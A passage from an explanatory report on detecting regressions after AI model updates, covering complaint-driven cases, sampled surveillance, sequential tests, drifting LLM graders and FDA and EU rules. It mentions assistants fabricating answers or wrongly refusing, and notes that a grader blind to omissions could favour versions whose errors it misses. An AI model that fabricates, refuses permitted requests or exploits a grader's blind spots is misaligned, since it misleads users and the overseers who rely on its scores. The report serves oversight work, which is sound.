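Like user reports, published cases leave out failures that nobody notices. Anthropic credits users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples online, but a similar decline in an assistant's advice about welfare benefits might never produce such a report. Successful updates rarely get a postmortem, so the cases can't show what proportion of updates cause damage. In its account, OpenAI mentions five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year but examines only the one it withdrew.

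A wave of complaints also doesn't prove that an update did damage. In 2025, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported a steady decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the team's investigation had found no conclusive large problem, only smaller faults and shifts in behaviour, some of which new features had encouraged. People also notice more of a model's limitations the longer they use it. Those who doubted that OpenAI had deliberately weakened GPT-4 in 2023 favoured this explanation. Rerunning saved requests on both versions can help separate these explanations, but the deletion bug in the Claude Code case would not have appeared in a fresh session.

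## Planned surveillance after release

Complaints led Anthropic to investigate Claude Code, but users don't complain about failures they don't notice. In planned surveillance, the developer decides before release which requests to watch, draws a random sample of them at regular intervals and labels every sampled answer. The developer also decides in advance what result will trigger an investigation or a rollback, which makes it harder to dismiss bad results once the update is popular.

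The sample includes fabrications that users believed, which complaints leave out. Its size is also known, so the developer can calculate a failure rate instead of a share of reports. Suppose the developer labels 1,000 random requests a week. It should find about 35 wrongful refusals and 15 fabrications at the old version's rates, and about 15 wrongful refusals and 35 fabrications at the new version's rates. Only about 200 of the 1,000 requests would come from the smaller group. To measure that group's rate more precisely, the developer can sample 500 requests from each group, then calculate the overall rate by weighting the larger group's rate by 0.8 and the smaller group's by 0.2.

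### A changed system or a changed case mix

A failure rate can rise after an update for reasons unrelated to the update. Suppose the old assistant fabricates answers to 0.5% of ordinary requests and 10.5% of questions about court decisions, which make up a tenth of all requests. Its overall fabrication rate is (0.9 × 0.5%) + (0.1 × 10.5%) = 1.5%. If a law school then adopts the assistant and these questions grow to 30% of requests, the rate rises to (0.7 × 0.5%) + (0.3 × 10.5%) = 3.5%. The update in the worked example caused the same rise, but here the assistant has not changed.

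*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways the data around a medical prediction model can change. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to each input stays the same, as with the law school. In label shift, an outcome becomes more or less common, as flu does with the seasons, but the patients who have it look the same. In concept drift, the right answer to the same input changes, for example because of a new medical guideline. An assistant that keeps giving last year's filing deadline after the date has moved is failing because of concept drift. Rerunning saved requests would miss this failure unless someone also updated the answer key.

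Dolin and colleagues propose testing first for a change in the data, then for a drop in performance larger than a set tolerance, and finally identifying the affected subgroups. The first test would detect the law school's arrival. But in the worked example the requests stayed the same, so a developer who ran the second test only when the first found a change would miss the shift. Testing performance also requires correct labels for new cases, which Dolin and colleagues note are often late, expensive or unavailable.

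A developer can separate the two explanations by comparing failure rates within each topic. In the law school example, the rates for ordinary and legal questions stay at 0.5% and 10.5%, which suggests the system hasn't changed. This works only if the developer has chosen the right topics, since the legal questions could themselves become harder. A more general method is to run the old version on the new requests.

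### Learning, potential and retention

Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, have built three measures on this idea. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, assume that the developer updates both the model and the test data at each step. If S(model, data) is a model's score on a set of data, the measures are:

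learning = S(new model, new data) − S(old model, new data)

potential = S(old model, old data) − S(old model, new data)

retention = weighted average of the new model's scores on all earlier data sets

Learning is the effect of the update on current cases. Potential is how much worse the old model does on the new data than on the old, so it shows how much ground an update could regain. Subtracting potential from learning gives the change that an ordinary before-and-after comparison would report:

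S(new model, new data) − S(old model, old data) = learning − potential

In Burgon and colleagues' toy example, the reported score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 in two scenarios for different reasons:

| | Old model, old data | Old model, new data | New model, new data | Learning | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Scenario B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

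In scenario A, the new test data are easier and the update achieved nothing. In scenario B, the whole gain comes from the update.

Retention measures whether the new model still works on the kinds of case that earlier versions handled. Older data count for less because patients and medical practice change. Burgon and colleagues weight each data set about 0.61 times as much as the next newer one, so with two earlier data sets, the newer would get 62% of the weight and the older 38%.

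The researchers tested the measures on X-ray images from two collections, treating each combination of collection and imaging technique as a separate population. They updated an image classifier four times as the mix of populations changed. Each step used 1,050 patients for training and 300 for testing, and the researchers averaged the results over 25 repetitions.

In the first simulation, one population gradually replaced another. Potential was highest when the new population first appeared, learning followed it closely, and both performance and retention stayed fairly stable. In the second, the researchers froze all but the last layer of the model, so it could learn little from new data. Performance fell step by step because learning never reached potential, but retention held steady. A before-and-after comparison would have shown the decline, but not whether the model was failing to adapt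 or forgetting.

The third simulation moved through three populations more quickly. Performance peaked at the second update, when potential was lowest, which suggests that easier test data explained much of the peak. The third update introduced a harder population. Performance on current data dipped but retention rose, so training on the harder data seems to have helped with earlier cases.

Half of the patients had the disease at every step, so the simulations did not test label shift. The researchers also used a single overall score, which can't reveal a shift in the composition of failures. In the worked example, learning is zero because both versions answer 95% of the same set of requests correctly. But the formulas work with any score, including one for each failure type. If the score is the share of answers without a fabrication, learning is 96.5% − 98.5% = −2 percentage points. If it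 is the share without a wrongful refusal, learning is +2 points. The developer can calculate the same measures for each group.

### Running the old version alongside the new one

The cleanest comparison in live use is a gradual release in which the developer randomly assigns users to the old or the new version during the same weeks. The law school's students, a news story or a change in the law would then affect both versions alike. With a before-and-after comparison, the developer has to rule out each such outside cause separately, including any that nobody has thought of.

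Assignment to the old or new version has to be random. If the new version goes first to volunteers or to one country, the two groups of users may differ in what they ask. Assigning people is also better than assigning individual requests, since someone who switches versions mid-conversation experiences a mixture of both.

Releasing an update to a small share of users first loses little precision if labelling capacity limits the sample size. If an assistant receives 200,000 requests a week and 5% go to the new version, that is still 10,000, many more than most developers could label. The developer can label 500 from each version and get the same precision as with an even split of traffic. The developer can also keep a small group on the old version after the main release, which helps to detect problems that take months to appear, although those users don't get the update's fixes.

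Another option is to send a copy of each live request to the old version without showing the user its answer. This gives paired results on current cases, but it works only for the first reply in a conversation, because the user's next message responds to what the new version wrote. It is also unsuitable for agents that take actions, such as sending emails or making payments, unless the developer blocks the old version from repeating them.

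How much testing and monitoring an update needs depends on the harm it could do. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a blinded offline comparison and a monitored rollout may be enough for a narrow, low-risk change to a medical system. It calls for a prospective study in the setting where clinicians will use the system for broad, high-risk changes that are hard to reverse. It also recommends setting rollback criteria in advance and assessing harms and subgroup failures separately.

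### Checking repeatedly without false alarms

If a developer labels answers and tests the results every week, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each test, because a 5% threshold limits that chance to 5% only for a single test. If an update changed nothing, five evenly spaced tests on the accumulating data would have about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm, and 20 tests would have about a 25% chance.

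Wald's sequential test, which Bhardwaj used to shorten tests of agents, allows repeated looks at the data. But it requires the developer to specify how large an increase to detect, and nobody knows in advance whether an update will raise fabrications by 20% or by a factor of ten. Martin Kulldorff and colleagues developed the maximised sequential probability ratio test for vaccine safety, where analysts face the same problem with side effects. At each look, the test uses whichever increase best fits the data so far. The analyst fixes the end of the surveillance period in advance and sets the alarm threshold so that the chance of any false alarm over the whole period is at most 5%.

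Suppose the developer labels equal numbers of requests from the two versions. If both are equally prone to fabrication, each fabrication is equally likely to come from either one. Let *c* be the number from the new version, *k* the number from the old version and *n* their sum. When *c* is larger than *k*:

statistic = *n* ln 2 + *c* ln(*c*/*n*) + *k* ln(*k*/*n*)

The last term is zero if *k* is zero, and the whole statistic is zero if *c* is no larger than *k*. If the developer plans to stop after 25 fabrications and raises an alarm when the statistic reaches 3.3, the chance of a false alarm at any point is 4.9%. The counts might develop like this:

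| Fabrications, new version | Fabrications, old version | Statistic | One-sided p-value of an ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2.77 | 6.3% |
| 6 | 2 | 1.05 | 14.5% |
| 10 | 3 | 1.99 | 4.6% |
| 13 | 3 | 3.37 | 1.1% |

The maximised test raises the alarm at the 16th fabrication. An ordinary test would have raised it by the 13th, but running that test after each of the 25 fabrications would carry an 11% chance of at least one false alarm.

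This plan is too short to be reliable. If the fabrication rate is 1.5% for the old version and 3.5% for the new one, 70% of fabrications come from the new version, and the plan has a 48% chance of detecting the difference. A single test after the 25th fabrication would have a 51% chance, so repeated testing reduces the chance of detection only slightly, and the main problem is too little data. At these rates, 25 fabrications correspond to only about 1,000 labelled requests. Monitoring for longer, with a slightly higher threshold, would detect the shift more often.

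Each failure type needs its own count, because a test on all failures together would detect nothing in the worked example. With many types, the thresholds also need a correction for multiple tests, such as Bonferroni's. The test detects only increases. With a threshold of 3.3, it can't raise an alarm before the fifth failure, so a single dangerous answer still needs immediate investigation.

If the old version is not running alongside the new one, the developer can compare the count *c* with the number expected from past rates. The statistic is *c* ln(*c*/expected) − (*c* − expected) whenever *c* exceeds the expected number. This version of the test is vulnerable to changes in case mix, so the law school's arrival could trigger a false alarm.

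Detecting problems that begin long after release requires a different tool, because months of good results dilute the evidence of a recent decline. A cumulative-sum chart adds up departures from the expected results and returns to zero when results are good, so it detects a decline sooner. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend risk-adjusted charts, which account for how ill each patient was and so partly correct for changes in case mix.

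### When the grader changes

Labelling thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so developers often use a language model as the grader. An update to the grader can then look like a change in the system. The measured fabrication rate depends on both:

measured rate = (true rate × share of fabrications caught) + ((1 − true rate) × share of sound answers wrongly flagged)

Suppose the true fabrication rate is 1.5%, and the grader catches 80% of fabrications and wrongly flags 0.3% of sound answers. The measured rate is also about 1.5%, because the two kinds of error cancel. If an update to the grader makes it wrongly flag 2.3% of sound answers, the measured rate rises to about 3.5%. This again matches the rise in the worked example, although the assistant has not changed.

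Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial AI scribes, which write notes from conversations between doctors and patients. In that audit, changing only the AI grader's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Abou Mrad and colleagues advise recording the grader's exact model, prompt and settings, and treating it as a new grader whenever its supplier updates it, even if the product's name stays the same.

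To detect such a change, they recommend regularly regrading a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled. The set has to be large enough for the change to be noticeable. In the example above, a set with 1,000 sound answers would show a rise from about three false flags to 23, but one with 100 might show none before the change and two after. Since fixed cases can't show how well the grader handles new kinds of request, clinicians also need to review new cases. If they disagree with the grader more often than before, the cause could be the grader, the system or the case mix. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose applying cumulative-sum charts and sequential tests to this disagreement rate as well.

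Running both versions at once solves much of the problem, because the same grader scores both sets of answers. It doesn't help if the grader's errors differ between the two versions, for example because it wrongly flags long answers and the new version writes longer ones.

A grader that never changes can still miss a shift if it detects one type of failure poorly. Across eight grader designs that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, language models were good at detecting added or altered facts in a clinical note, but little better than chance at detecting missing ones. If an update made a scribe invent fewer facts and omit more, the grader's scores could improve while patients lost instructions about when to seek emergency care. The risk grows when developers use the grader's scores to choose between versions, because this favours versions whose errors the grader misses.

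A grader can have a high rate of agreement with clinicians and still miss unsafe notes. Abou Mrad and colleagues give a constructed example in which a grader disagrees with clinicians on 10 of 100 notes, passing five unsafe notes and flagging five safe ones. If 50 notes are unsafe, the grader catches 90% of them. If only five are unsafe, it catches none, but its agreement with the clinicians is still 90%. Clinicians therefore need to review a random sample of the answers that the grader passed, without knowing its verdict.

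### What regulators ask for

In the United States, a significant change to an authorised medical device usually requires a new application to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get approval in advance by describing the changes it intends to make, how it will test and release them, and what the risks are. The manufacturer can then make each covered change without applying again (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

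FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August, revised a version from December 2024. The FDA Group's *RA/QA News Roll* (2025), a trade newsletter, reports that the revision removed references to Biden-era AI policy, which suggests that the technical advice changed little.

The December 2024 version of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* covers patient subgroups more fully than failure types. In a list of example questions, the agency asks which high-risk subgroups the manufacturer will test and how it will notice changes in subpopulations after release. The agency also asks how the manufacturer will track misdiagnoses that don't count as adverse events, and whether there are criteria for rolling back an update. Another question is whether the manufacturer will rerun earlier patients'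 data on the updated model and tell patients about clinically meaningful differences, which comes close to a paired comparison of live cases.

The agency mostly divides failures into missed cases and false alarms, and it asks manufacturers to show that reducing one does not increase the other unacceptably. In one hypothetical example, the manufacturer of a patient monitor may retrain it to reduce false alarms only if the monitor still detects nearly as many emergencies as before. The agency also wants each new version compared with both the original device and the latest one, which guards against small losses adding up unnoticed over several updates.

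The guidance is non-binding, and FDA staff stressed in a webinar on the December version, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), that the plans are optional. Abou Mrad and colleagues add that the guidance sets no standards for validating language models as graders. Dolin and colleagues cite an earlier review, which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after release.

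The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to systematically collect data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its lifetime. Under Article 88, they must also report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents that could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. This could cover an update that makes failures more harmful without making them more common. The article does not require manufacturers to break these incidents down by patient group.

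Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The article doesn't mention groups or types of failure. It covers groups indirectly, because the technical documentation must give the system's accuracy for the specific groups it is meant to serve. A provider could therefore comply with the wording of Article 72 while tracking only broad measures of performance. The duties for high-risk systems will start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

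### Updates that users cannot see into

An update can meet all of these requirements and still change what users should expect. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) use that term for cases where users can't tell why a system now gives a different output for the same input. Under the AI Act, a provider has to repeat the formal assessment of a system if its purpose changes or if an unplanned change affects whether it meets the requirements, but many updates meet neither condition.

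Ferrario and Hatherley imagine a system that helps doctors decide whether to treat stroke patients where they are or transfer them to a specialist centre. After new scanner software changes the images, the provider retrains the model, and its overall performance improves slightly. But the system recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and borderline cases switch more often between treatment and transfer. If a doctor who doesn't know about the update makes a wrong decision four days later, the provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew what had changed.

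Telling users about every update would overwhelm them, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold. The provider records a set of measures at release and recalculates them after each update. If the total distance from the original values exceeds the threshold, the provider tells users what has changed and for whom, for example with a short notice on the screen where doctors make their decisions.

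Whether the threshold works depends on which measures the provider tracks. In the worked example, a provider that tracks only the overall error rate would calculate a distance of zero and not notify users, while one that tracks refusals and fabrications separately would calculate four percentage points, two for each. Ferrario and Hatherley leave the choice of measures and limits to each provider and have not yet tested whether such notices help people rely on a system appropriately.
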